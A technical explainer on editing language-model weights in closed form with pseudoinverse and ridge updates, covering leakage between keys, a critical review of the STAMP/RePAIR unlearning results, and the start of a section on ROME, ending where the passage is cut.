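# Editing model weights in closed form from a single example: pseudoinverse updates, what they preserve and what they damage

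## How a linear layer can be edited from one example

Model editing changes what a trained neural network does by altering its weights directly, without further training. The standard example is changing a fact, so that a language model that completes "Chrome was developed by" with "Google" answers "Apple" instead. Other edits make a model forget an item or stop recognising one class of image. Fine-tuning, which continues training on new examples in many small steps, can do the same jobs, but *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) points to the computation it requires and the risk of overfitting and losing older knowledge. A closed-form edit uses a formula to compute the weight change in one step. A single-sample edit takes its target from one example, but may use other data to decide what to preserve.

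Most such edits work on a linear layer, a matrix W that multiplies an input vector to give an output vector. Changing the output for one chosen input is easy, since a large matrix has far more entries than a single input-output pair determines. The difficulty is that the edit can also change the outputs for other inputs. The Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the ordinary matrix inverse, gives the smallest change to W that produces the new output, and a line of algebra then gives the effect of that change on every other input.

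### Keys and values in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. Every layer adds two contributions to that vector. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token separately. Inside the block, an up-projection matrix U turns the normalised running vector h into a longer vector, typically four times as long according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A nonlinearity σ acts on each entry, in the simplest case by setting negative entries to zero. The down-projection matrix W brings the result back to the original width:

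m = W σ(U h)

The model then adds m to the running vector. Feed-forward blocks hold most of the network's weights. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) counted 8d² weights in the feed-forward block of a layer of width d and 4d² in its attention.

Closed-form editors of language models usually rewrite the down-projection. The vector that enters it, σ(U h), is the key k, and the vector that leaves it is the value. In the Chrome example, Park and colleagues take the key at the last token of the name. They interpret the key as representing the subject, and the value as representing the relation and the object ("was developed by", "Google"). *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that shifting the value has the same effect as shifting the running vector by the same amount, because the model adds the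 value directly to the running vector.

The word "key" has a second meaning in this literature. Geva and colleagues apply it to single hidden units, so that each row of the up-projection is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching part of the down-projection is its value. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern, such as text about television shows, for each of 160 units sampled from a 16-layer model. Yet a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 units in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its units. Because the layer's output combines so many units, it makes sense to treat the whole hidden vector as one key, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) does. From here on, "key" means the whole hidden vector.

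### The pseudoinverse and the smallest edit

An ordinary inverse exists only for a square matrix that sends no two inputs to the same output. E. H. Moore described a substitute for all other matrices in 1920, and Roger Penrose rediscovered it in 1955. Barata and Hussein (2011), in *The Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse. A Tutorial Review of the Theory*, define it by a short list of conditions. For a matrix A with real entries, the pseudoinverse A⁺ is the only matrix for which

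- A A⁺ A = A
- A⁺ A A⁺ = A⁺
- A A⁺ and A⁺ A are both symmetric.

If A is invertible, its pseudoinverse A⁺ is its inverse. Otherwise, A⁺y is a least-squares solution to Ax = y, meaning that no x brings Ax closer to y. If several x come equally close, A⁺y is the shortest of them. Barata and Hussein prove that every other such x is A⁺y plus a nonzero vector that A maps to zero. These two vectors are orthogonal, so their sum is longer than A⁺y.

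For a single column vector k the pseudoinverse is simple enough to write down at once:

k⁺ = kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Here kᵀ is k written as a row, and ‖k‖² = k·k is its squared length. The first two conditions hold because k⁺k = 1, and k k⁺ = k kᵀ/‖k‖² is symmetric.

Now suppose that the layer should return v when it receives k. At present it returns Wk, so the residual is r = v − Wk, and the change Δ has to satisfy Δk = r. Take Δ one row at a time. Row i, written a, must satisfy a·k = rᵢ. Split a into a part along k and a part at right angles to k. The second part contributes nothing to a·k and only lengthens the row, so the shortest row has none of it, and what remains is rᵢ kᵀ/‖k‖². Stacking the rows gives the single-sample edit:

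Δ = r kᵀ / ‖k‖² = r k⁺

This is a rank-one update, a column vector times a row vector. Its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is ‖r‖/‖k‖.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove the same result in a different setting. They asked what weight change would have the same effect on a transformer block as a stretch of prompt text, and found this formula, applied to the first matrix of the feed-forward block. The change is mathematically equivalent to reading the prompt, and nobody computes it when the model runs. The theorem still applies to editing, because the change it describes is the unique smallest one and leaves the output unchanged for every input orthogonal to k.

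The pseudoinverse edit is also equivalent to a single step of gradient descent. One step on the squared error ½‖Wk − v‖² adds r kᵀ, times the learning rate, to W. With a learning rate of 1/‖k‖², the step makes Wk exactly equal to v and is identical to the pseudoinverse edit. Training only W towards v on this one example, with a smaller learning rate, would move W along the same line in smaller steps.

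### Leakage

For any other input x, the edited matrix shifts the output by

Δx = r (k·x)/(k·k)

The shift always lies along r, and only its amount depends on x. The leakage, (k·x)/(k·k), is the output shift for x as a fraction of the shift for k. It equals the cosine of the angle between x and k, multiplied by the length of x divided by the length of k.

If k = (3, 4) and r = (5, 0), then k·k = 25, and Δ has first row (0.6, 0.8) and second row (0, 0).

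| Input x | k·x | Leakage | Shift in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the key itself | 25 | 100% | (5, 0) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0% | (0, 0) |
| (4, 3) | 24 | 96% | (4.8, 0) |
| (8, 6) | 48 | 192% | (9.6, 0) |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −100% | (−5, 0) |

The input (4, −3) is at right angles to the key, so the edit doesn't change its output. The input (4, 3) points in nearly the same direction as the key, so its output changes by almost the full shift. Leakage can exceed 100% when the other input is longer than the key, and it is negative when that input points away from the key.

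Whether 96% is good or bad depends on what (4, 3) stands for. If it is the key for a reworded question about Chrome, the edit has generalized as it should, but if it is the key for Firefox, the edit has probably changed the model's answer about Firefox's developer too. The formula uses only the geometry of the keys, so it treats wanted and unwanted leakage the same way.

The amount of leakage in a real layer therefore has to be measured. Keys are unlikely to be as close to perpendicular as random directions, which have a typical cosine of about 1/64 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If they were, single-sample edits would do almost no harm. Where the nonlinearity sets negative entries to zero, no key has a negative entry, so leakage is never negative and is zero only for keys that share no active unit. If every key activated a random fifth of the units, all equally strongly, leakage between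 unrelated keys would average roughly 20%. This figure is only an illustration, because unequal strengths would lower it, shared features would raise it, and many newer models use nonlinearities or gates that let negative entries through.

Park and colleagues offer indirect evidence that keys share a common part. They collected the keys of 10,000 subjects, found the directions in which those keys were jointly strongest, and removed those directions from the key before editing. On Llama-3-8B, their method left 74.2% of neighbouring facts intact, compared with 31.0% for AlphaEdit, the strongest earlier editor in their comparison. They also restricted the value, so the change to the key may not account for all of the improvement.

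In an image classifier, leakage can extend an edit from one sample to its whole class. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used the plain formula as a baseline on the last layer of ResNet-18, fine-tuned on the Imagenette set of photographs. An edit built from a single sample's key cut accuracy on the target class to near zero, with little effect on the other classes. If the target class was "church", for example, other pictures of churches evidently had keys close enough to the edited one to receive most of the shift. Leakage to other classes was not necessarily small. If the edit mainly lowers the score for "church", leakage to a picture of a golf ball lowers a score that was already below the top one, so the answer stays the same. A middle layer of a language model lacks this protection, because its output feeds many further computations.

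The smallest edit is not necessarily the least harmful, because the Frobenius norm treats every direction of key space alike, while real text uses some directions heavily and others hardly at all. Later editing methods correct for this with the key covariance, the average of key times key-transposed over ordinary text. A small weight change does limit the worst case, since the output for any input shifts by at most the size of the change times the input's length. Courrieu (2005), in *Fast Computation of Moore-Penrose Inverse Matrices*, made a similar case for minimum-norm weights, which keep a network's output from varying too steeply.

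### Several examples and the ridge term

Adding up separate single-sample edits goes wrong when the keys overlap, because each edit leaks onto the other's key. The pseudoinverse handles the whole set at once. With the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the residuals as the columns of R, the smallest change with ΔK = R is

Δ = R K⁺, where K⁺ = (KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ

The second expression, which Barata and Hussein derive, holds as long as no key is a linear combination of the others. The matrix KᵀK contains the dot products between the keys, and its inverse corrects for their overlap. If no update can meet all the demands exactly, R K⁺ minimizes the sum of the squared errors.

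An exact fit can require a large edit. Suppose k = (3, 4) and r = (5, 0) as before, but the output for (4, 3) must also stay unchanged. The first row of Δ becomes (−15/7, 20/7), about three and a half times the size of the original edit. The first output for (4, −3), which the single-sample edit left unchanged, now shifts by −17.1. Because two nearly parallel keys differ only slightly, the edit must act strongly along their difference to change one key's output without changing the other's.

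Ridge regression softens the demand. It minimises ‖ΔK − R‖² + λ‖Δ‖², where the second part penalises large changes, and the solution is

Δ = R Kᵀ (KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The ridge term λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, guarantees that the inverse exists. For one key, the formula reduces to r kᵀ/(‖k‖² + λ), which is the earlier edit scaled down slightly. With ‖k‖² = 25 and λ = 1, the key gets 25/26 of its intended shift, and every other input's shift shrinks by the same factor. The table gives the first component of each shift for an edit with two keys.

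| Edit | Shift at (3, 4), wanted 5 | Shift at (4, 3), wanted 0 | Shift at (4, −3) | Size of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample | 5 | 4.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Two keys, λ = 1 | 3.7 | 1.2 | −8.4 | 1.84 |
| Two keys, λ = 0.01 | 4.97 | 0.02 | −17.0 | 3.54 |
| Two keys, no ridge term | 5 | 0 | −17.1 | 3.57 |

As λ approaches zero, the ridge solution approaches the pseudoinverse solution. Barata and Hussein prove this for every matrix, even when KKᵀ has no inverse, by considering one direction at a time. In each direction, the pseudoinverse divides by α, the strength of the keys in that direction, while the ridge solution divides by α + λ. In the example, α is 49 along the direction the two keys share and 1 along the direction that separates them. Setting λ = 1 barely changes the edit's action along the first direction but halves it along the second, which caused the damage. Directions with α = 0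 contribute nothing for any λ.

In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of objective to build an editor for long streams of facts. As above, they penalise distance from the original weights. Textbook ridge regression penalises the weights themselves, which would pull a trained matrix towards zero. They add a second penalty for disturbing a chosen set of preserved keys, and show that the solution is unique whenever the first penalty is positive.

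*AnyEdit++* (2026) calls leakage between simultaneous edits "crosstalk". Edit t acts on key j with strength kₜᵀAkⱼ, where A is the matrix that weights the directions of key space, (KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹ in the ridge case. With λ = 1 in the table above, the first edit acts on its own key with strength 0.74 and on the other key with strength 0.24. *AnyEdit++* recommends keys with low cosine similarity, under the stated assumption that A is well-conditioned, meaning that it weights all directions roughly equally. Nearly parallel keys make A less well-conditioned, and in the example it weights one direction 25 times as heavily as the other.

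This algebra predates transformers. Meng and colleagues trace the linear associative memory to papers by Kohonen and by Anderson in 1972. Such a matrix stores a set of pairs with the least squared error when W = VK⁺, where V holds the values. The overlap problem also appeared early in the Hopfield network, which recalls a stored pattern by settling into it. Correlated patterns interfere with each other during recall, and *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (2025) describes the resulting errors and the projection method that Kanter and Sompolinsky devised to counter them. Personnaz and colleagues had also arrived at the pseudoinverse, in the "associating learning rule" that *Storing cycles in Hopfield-type networks with pseudoinverse learning rule* (2012) restates. The rule removes crosstalk among the stored patterns and raises the capacity of a network of N neurons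 to N patterns, according to the review *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024).

*Learning the Pseudoinverse Solution to Network Weights* (Tapson and van Schaik, 2012) computes the weights one example at a time. It adapts a method that Greville published in 1960, in which each new example changes the weights by its residual times a row vector. With the paper's starting values, the first step is exactly the ridge version of the single-sample edit. Editing a language model differs from editing any of these memories because their builders had the full list of stored pairs, and nobody has such a list for a matrix that came out of training.

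### From the edited layer to the whole model

The formula guarantees only that the edited matrix returns v when its input is exactly k, and with a ridge term it returns v only approximately. Whether the model then outputs "Apple" depends on the layers above and on whether v was a good choice. Park and colleagues describe the usual way to find v, which is to use gradient descent to search for a shift of the running vector that makes the new answer likely. This search doesn't change the weights. "Closed-form" therefore describes how the editor writes v into the matrix, though v itself may come from an iterative search.

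The key also varies with context, because the words before "Chrome" change the vector that reaches the down-projection. Editors therefore commonly average the keys they collect after various prefixes. With the plain formula, leakage to those collected keys then averages exactly 100%, though it is higher in some contexts and lower in others, and may be much lower in a context unlike any of the prefixes. Every token of every text passes through the edited matrix. Leaked shifts enter the running vectors, attention can carry them to later tokens, and the formula does not limit their effect on the remaining layers.

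Researchers therefore judge an edit by running the whole model. They measure efficacy (success on the edit's own prompt), generalisation (success on rephrasings of that prompt) and specificity (the share of unrelated prompts whose answers don't change). The harder specificity tests use prompts with a different subject but the same relation and the same old answer. For example, after the Chrome edit, "Gmail was developed by" should still lead to "Google".

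Meng and colleagues, who built the CounterFact benchmark of 21,919 false facts to insert, count an edit as effective if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Park and colleagues count it as effective if the model generates the new answer. They test only facts that the unedited model gets right, so specificity starts at 100%. Under Meng and colleagues' scoring, unedited GPT-2 XL has a specificity of only 78.1%, so percentages from the two papers are hard to compare.

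The choice of unrelated prompts matters even more. The older zsRE benchmark draws them from a large pool of facts, few of which are closely related to the edited subject. Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered its zsRE specificity only from 24.2% to 23.2%. The same method cut the score from 78.1% to 40.4% on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects.

Utility is the model's performance on everything that the edit should not change. Common measures are accuracy on general benchmarks and perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token, so a model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Lower is better. Because perplexity is an average over ordinary text, it reflects broad damage well but can miss harm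 to a few subjects, as can benchmark accuracy. When Park and colleagues applied MEMIT, an editor that writes many facts together, to Qwen2.5-7B, the model's general-capability score rose from 28.9 to 34.8 while its specificity fell from 100% to 9.2%.

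## STAMP: forgetting one item with a pseudoinverse

RePAIR, a system that appeared in April 2026, lets users remove knowledge from a language model by telling it in conversation what to forget. In one demonstration, the model describes Maya Taylor, a made-up person, as a 32-year-old lawyer based in Dubai. After the user writes "Forget everything about Maya Taylor", the model replies that it can't provide information about her. Mistral-7B, the "watchdog", detects the request and identifies what to forget. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the "surgeon", then writes code that changes the weights of the "patient", Llama-3-8B, which is the model the user is talking to.

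RePAIR introduces an editing method called STAMP (Steering Through Activation Manipulation with PseudoInverse). STAMP involves no training and is meant to work from a single example, so it is a practical test of the formula in the previous section.

### The target and the solve

An editor that replaces one fact with another needs a new answer to write in. STAMP needs only the internal activity that goes with a refusal. It runs 200 refusal prompts through the model and averages the activations in the feed-forward block, then does the same for the prompts it should forget. The difference is the steering vector:

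s = (average activation on refusal prompts) − (average activation on forget prompts)

The wanted output for each forget example is its present output plus s. For each retained example, the wanted output is the present one. With the keys as the columns of K and the wanted outputs as the columns of V, STAMP computes

W_new = V Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The STAMP paper puts examples in rows, so its formula is the transpose of this one. The paper calls the method a pseudoinverse update, but the λI term makes it a ridge solution.

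When there is only one item to forget, the average over the forget prompts is that item's own activation. This average cancels when STAMP adds s to the item's activation, so the target is the average refusal activation. The edit is meant to make the matrix treat this prompt like a typical refusal prompt, whatever the prompt is about. The refusal can still mention Taylor by name, because the running vector and the attention layers carry the name past the edited block.

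The edit uses the item to forget, the 200 refusal prompts, and a buffer of retained examples no larger than 10% of the full retain set. The STAMP paper lists this buffer as a limitation because keeping such data on a user's device may conflict with privacy law.

Inverting a d × d matrix takes on the order of d³ operations. A low-rank variant, STAMP-LR, approximates the matrix of examples as a product of two thin matrices, K ≈ AB, where A has r columns and B has r rows. The pseudoinverse of the product is B⁺A⁺, and computing each factor takes an r × r inversion, so the number of operations falls to roughly r³ + r²d. For d = 4,096, the width of Llama-3-8B, and r = 64, that is about 4,000 times fewer operations. The measured saving was much smaller, with running time on the harmful-knowledge task described below falling from 7.13 to 4.25 minutes. Most of the remaining time probably goes to other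 steps, such as running the examples through the model.

Most of this design had appeared a year earlier in *LUNAR* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which RePAIR doesn't cite. LUNAR uses the same steering vector, sets the same targets and derives the same ridge formula. Its reference prompts are either harmful requests, which a safety-trained model refuses, or questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of an invented country. LUNAR edits only the down-projection and takes one key per token, whereas STAMP takes one per example. Shen and colleagues judged the matrix inversion too computationally demanding for practical use, so they kept the formula as a proof that a solution exists and reached the targets by gradient descent from the old weights.

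### Solving for the matrix or for the change

The old matrix W doesn't appear in STAMP's formula. It matters only through the wanted outputs, which STAMP computes from the model's present ones. The formula in the previous section gave a change Δ to add to W. With the same keys and the same wanted outputs, that approach gives

W_new = W + (V − WK) Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Both versions aim at the same outputs for the examples in K, but they can treat every other input very differently.

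Suppose W is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, and the edit should make (1, 0) produce (1, 1). Solving for the change to W leaves the output for (0, 1) unchanged, but solving for the whole matrix sends (0, 1) to zero because no example specifies another output for it. The table also shows the results of adding (0, 1) as a retained example.

| Examples in K | λ | Solving for | Output for (1, 0), wanted (1, 1) | Output for (0, 1), originally (0, 1) |
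|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | the matrix | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 0 | the change | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | the matrix | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | the change | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.25 | the matrix | (0.8, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.25 | the change | (1, 0.8) | (0, 1) |

When the examples span the input space, solving for the change to the matrix and solving for the matrix itself give the same result unless there is a ridge term. With a ridge term, solving for the change makes the edit slightly too weak, whereas solving for the matrix shrinks all its outputs, including the one for the retained example.

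The gap between them has an exact form. Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves

−λ W (K Kᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Solving for the whole matrix therefore removes a fraction λ/(α + λ) of what the old matrix did in a direction where the examples have strength α. The loss is negligible when α is much larger than λ, and it reaches half when α equals λ. In a direction that no example covers, the old behaviour disappears entirely, however small λ is. Wang and colleagues avoid this pull towards zero by penalising distance from the original weights.

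STAMP's examples cannot span the input space if each contributes one key. In Llama-3-8B, the keys of the down-projection have 14,336 entries, and the inputs to the other two feed-forward matrices have 4,096. RePAIR's largest experiment used 1,000 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain, which gives at most 2,000 independent directions. One harmful item plus a tenth of the 500 retained questions gives at most 51. A matrix fitted to 51 keys maps to zero every input that is orthogonal to all of them.

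Taking one key per token would help a great deal. A thousand profiles of 50 tokens each would supply 50,000 keys, enough in principle to span either space. Directions with α below λ would still lose more than half of their content.

Gradient descent avoids the problem. Like the single-sample edit, its steps don't change the matrix's output for inputs orthogonal to every training key. LUNAR's training therefore behaves like solving for the change to the matrix, at least with plain gradient descent and no penalty on the size of the weights, even though the formula in its convergence proof solves for the whole matrix.

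Other closed-form unlearning methods use the old matrix W explicitly. *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) solves for a matrix to add to W. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) multiplies W by a correction, or adds one when there are several samples. The closed-form method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the part of W that acts on hazardous directions, projects it so that it has no effect on a chosen set of harmless directions, and subtracts the result from W.

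Good performance in RePAIR's experiments is weak evidence about whether they ran the formula as printed. They mostly edited layer 7 alone, and a transformer can often do without one of its middle blocks, so the model could perform well even if the old matrix was lost. The running vector bypasses each block, so if a block returns zero, the later layers still receive everything that came before. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) removed attention and feed-forward blocks from Llama-3-8B one at a time. Apart from three critical blocks at the start of the network, average accuracy on six question-answering datasets dropped by only 1.6%. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing a complete middle layer from GPT-2-Medium raised perplexity from 19.19 to between 20.17 and 20.43. STAMP could therefore have erased most of layer 7's feed-forward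 block without causing a large rise in perplexity.

A second RePAIR experiment, which edited every layer, is more informative because two of the three blocks that Zhang and colleagues found critical are the feed-forward blocks of layers 0 and 1. Removing any one of the three lowered performance by 29.3% on average and often left the model guessing. Yet RePAIR reports a perplexity of 6.02 after editing every layer, against 6.07 after editing layer 7 alone. If the printed formula had replaced every feed-forward matrix with one fitted to at most 2,000 keys, this result would be very surprising. It would be less so if most real text used only a few directions and the examples covered those. More likely, the experiments solved for the change to each matrix, used many more keys than one per example, or both, unless the reported figure is wrong. The code behind the experiments would settle this.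 In the full system, the surgeon model writes the repair code for each request, so the version of the formula could vary between requests.

### Gate and up matrices

STAMP applies its solve to all three matrices of the feed-forward block. The previous section described a block with one matrix before the nonlinearity. Llama models have two, a gate matrix G and an up matrix U, and multiply their results entry by entry (⊙):

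m = W (σ(G h) ⊙ U h)

A linear solve makes sense for the down-projection W because W directly controls what the block adds to the running vector. Batorski and colleagues point out that G and U do not, because their outputs must first pass through the nonlinearity and the multiplication. They also found that editing U did worse than editing W on all five of their benchmarks.

A linear solve can still make Gh and Uh equal to any chosen vectors for a given h, but choosing those vectors is hard. Suppose the target for each matrix is its average output on refusal prompts, and consider one hidden unit with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. On one refusal prompt, the gate matrix gives 2 and the up matrix gives 0, and on another the values are swapped. The unit's activation is 0 on both prompts. Both averages are 1, however, so a solve that reaches both targets exactly produces an activation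 of 1.

Editing G and U also changes the key that reaches W. If the solve for W uses keys from the unedited model, it fits the wrong inputs, and even the forget example may not get its target output. An implementation can avoid this by editing G and U first, rerunning the examples, and solving for W with the new keys.

Such an edit may still stop the model from giving the old answer, since almost any large disturbance to the right block could do that. A fluent refusal is better evidence that the steering works as intended. In reported tests of the complete system on harmful knowledge, 98.27% of responses after a STAMP edit expressed a lack of knowledge, as graded by Mistral-7B, the same model that served as watchdog.

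### Results on Llama-3-8B

The main experiments tested forgetting on three kinds of content. For harmful knowledge, the developers took 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. For misinformation, they took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and corrupted the answers. For personal data, they had Mistral-7B write 2,000 profiles of invented people. They split each dataset equally into a forget set and a retain set.

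The STAMP experiments use a model trained to answer the WMDP and MMLU questions in its own words, so the accuracies are not comparable with the usual multiple-choice scores. The model must also have learned the invented profiles through fine-tuning. Something a model has just learned may be easier to remove than a fact it saw many times during pretraining.

The evaluation used accuracy on the forget and retain sets for the first two tasks. For personal data, it used ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of a reference text reappears in the same order in the model's answer. It used perplexity on TinyStories, a collection of short stories in simple English, as a proxy for general utility.

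| Task | Method | Forget score | Retain score | Perplexity | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful knowledge | STAMP | 0.00 | 70.13 | 6.55 | 7.13 |
| Harmful knowledge | STAMP-LR | 0.00 | 73.27 | 7.00 | 4.25 |
| Misinformation | STAMP | 0.00 | 80.13 | 6.02 | 4.25 |
| Misinformation | STAMP-LR | 0.00 | 84.47 | 7.39 | 2.57 |
| Personal data | STAMP | 0.00 | 0.79 | 6.07 | 6.48 |
| Personal data | STAMP-LR | 0.00 | 0.88 | 8.17 | 4.01 |

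Retain accuracy on harmful knowledge was 78.50 without unlearning, so STAMP lost about eight points and STAMP-LR about five. On misinformation, STAMP-LR came within a point of the 85.30 reached by a model that had never seen the forget set. TinyStories perplexity stayed between about 6 and 8, which the developers describe as comparable to that model's. This is a narrow test of utility, since simple stories require little factual knowledge.

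All six baselines use training. Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set, and RMU pushes the activations for forget prompts towards a random direction. The others are NPO, FLAT, WGA and ASU. Most of the baselines also brought forget scores close to zero, so they differ mainly in what else they damaged. Gradient ascent and the two methods closest to it, NPO and WGA, raised perplexity to between 10 and 12.

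RMU had higher retain accuracy on the harmful-knowledge task (74.63) than either version of STAMP. ASU, which smooths the model's attention, scored 0.87 on retained profiles, well above STAMP's 0.79. The STAMP paper nevertheless claims to outperform all six baselines. Both versions of STAMP are faster than the baselines, which took around 12 minutes on harmful knowledge, 6 on misinformation and 10 on personal data. STAMP-LR was about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

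STAMP cannot supply a correction for misinformation because it sends every request to the same average refusal activation. In the published example from the misinformation task, the model gives the pH of water as 5, and the user objects. After the edit, the model no longer repeats the error, but it responds that it isn't certain instead of giving the right answer, which is about 7.

To choose which layer to edit, STAMP's developers measured how much the activations for WMDP questions differed from those for refusal prompts. The difference was largest at layer 7. Editing only that layer gave a retained ROUGE-L of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for editing all layers.

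They varied the rank of STAMP-LR on the personal-data task. Retention improved steadily as r grew, and perplexity fell:

| Rank r | Forget ROUGE-L | Retain ROUGE-L | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 6.45 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 6.21 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 6.10 |
| 128 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 6.07 |

Shrinking the retain buffer had little effect on retained profiles, whose ROUGE-L was 0.90 with the full retain set and 0.88 with a tenth of it. Perplexity changed more, rising from 7.07 to 8.83. The developers describe performance as stable, but a 25% rise in perplexity is considerable, and the method would need to use the 10% buffer on a user's own device. The algebra of the whole-matrix version would predict this pattern. Fewer examples cover fewer directions, so the edit damages unrelated text before it damages the retained examples. But this is only weak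 support for that version, because perplexity didn't rise steadily as the buffer shrank. It was 8.74 with half of the retain set and 8.21 with a quarter.

### The one-example test and other inconsistencies

In the most important experiment for single-sample editing, each method had to forget one harmful item. The STAMP paper reports that all six baselines failed, with a forget accuracy of 100, while both versions of STAMP scored zero.

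| Method | Items to forget | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 500 | 0.00 | 70.13 | 6.55 |
| STAMP | 1 | 0.00 | 70.13 | 6.55 |
| STAMP-LR | 500 | 0.00 | 73.27 | 7.00 |
| STAMP-LR | 1 | 0.00 | 73.27 | 7.00 |

The one-example rows match the main results to the last digit. The two experiments should have produced different steering vectors, keys and weights, so identical retain accuracy and perplexity for both methods are very unlikely to be a coincidence. It is much more likely that the developers copied the figures from the main table, either by mistake or because they ran only one of the two experiments. The table is therefore poor evidence of how much a one-example edit damages the model. If the eight-point loss were real, it would be a lot of damage for removing a single answer.

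The baseline figures are odd too. The developers say the baselines failed because the retain set drowned out the signal from the one forget example. If so, the retained answers should have survived well. But RMU's retain accuracy was 39.27, compared with 74.63 when it had 500 items to forget, and the best baseline in the one-example test reached only 53.12. The developers trained for one pass through the data here and two in the main experiments, which doesn't obviously explain so large a drop.

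The text and the rank table contradict each other on low ranks. According to the text, forgetting is incomplete below r = 64, with residual forget scores. In the table, the forget score is 0.00 at every rank, and retention suffers instead. No row of the rank table matches STAMP-LR's main result on the same task, either. The r = 128 row has the same retained ROUGE-L, 0.88, but its perplexity is 6.07, compared with 8.17 in the main result.

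The reported running times are also inconsistent. The table lists 4.36 seconds for editing layer 7 alone and 15.40 seconds for editing all layers, but the text gives 91 and 347 seconds. STAMP-LR's time on personal data is 4.01 minutes in the main table and 4.01 seconds in the retain-buffer table, which suggests that one of the units is wrong. The size of the speed advantage is therefore uncertain, though none of this affects whether STAMP forgets.

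Even the perfect forget scores on personal data are hard to reconcile with the published example. The refusal "I'm unable to provide information about Maya Taylor" shares two words with a profile that begins "Maya Taylor is a 32-year-old lawyer". If the profile is the reference text, the refusal's ROUGE-L is above zero, and an average of 0.00 over a thousand people would require that almost no refusal repeated a name. Shen and colleagues saw this effect with LUNAR, whose refusals repeated words from the question. On a dataset of invented authors, its forget score for Llama2-7B stayed at 0.109 on the related measure ROUGE-1.

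RePAIR also doesn't test a series of requests, although people would use an interactive system that way. A second edit would start from weights that the first had changed, so the losses could accumulate. When Shen and colleagues made two requests in a row, LUNAR's retain score on Llama2-7B was 0.848, compared with 0.922 in their single-request test.

### What the results support

If the main table's figures come from real runs, they support the modest claim that a formula can redirect Llama-3-8B's feed-forward activations so that the model stops answering several hundred chosen questions, while still answering most of the retained ones and predicting simple text about as well as before. It is unclear whether that formula is the one printed in the paper.

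LUNAR makes the underlying idea more credible. On a dataset of invented business contracts, Shen and colleagues made three models forget everything about one contract. Forget scores ranged from 0.007 to 0.063, and retain scores from 0.922 to 1.000. They also removed individual facts that the models had learned in pretraining, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. All three models then had a forget score of zero, with retain scores of about 0.98 for Llama2-7B and Qwen2-7B and about 0.86 for Gemma-7B.

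Those results are better evidence than RePAIR's own one-example table that redirection towards a refusal can remove a single answer with little other damage. They also suggest that training can work when there is only one item to forget. LUNAR trains the edited matrix towards an explicit target output, which gradient ascent lacks. The choice of target may therefore matter more than the choice between a formula and gradient descent, especially since plain gradient descent on a single linear layer approaches the same solution as the formula.

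In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish unlearning from behavioural suppression, which blocks an answer but may leave it recoverable, and say that refusal alone doesn't establish removal. This objection applies particularly to STAMP because its target is refusal and it edits one layer, leaving unchanged whatever other layers store about the item. RePAIR's experiments don't include attempts to recover the forgotten information.

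Shen and colleagues tried to recover forgotten answers from a version of LUNAR that edits several layers. For Llama2-7B, rewording the questions raised the forget score only from 0.007 to 0.019. Skipping the edited layers raised it to 0.117, and storing the weights at 4-bit precision raised it to 0.167. They attribute much of the increase from skipping layers to chance word matches and lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. For most of the other questions about the contract, the model gave a wrong date, a wrong price or an invented address.

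## ROME: locating a fact and rewriting it

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) writes in a new answer, whereas STAMP pushes everything to be forgotten towards the same refusal. Meng and colleagues built ROME partly to test a theory about where GPT models store facts. In one of their examples, GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the edit should make it answer "Paris". ROME requires a layer to edit, a key that represents the subject, and a value that produces the new answer. A formula then writes the key and value into the layer's down-projection.

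### Choosing a layer by causal tracing

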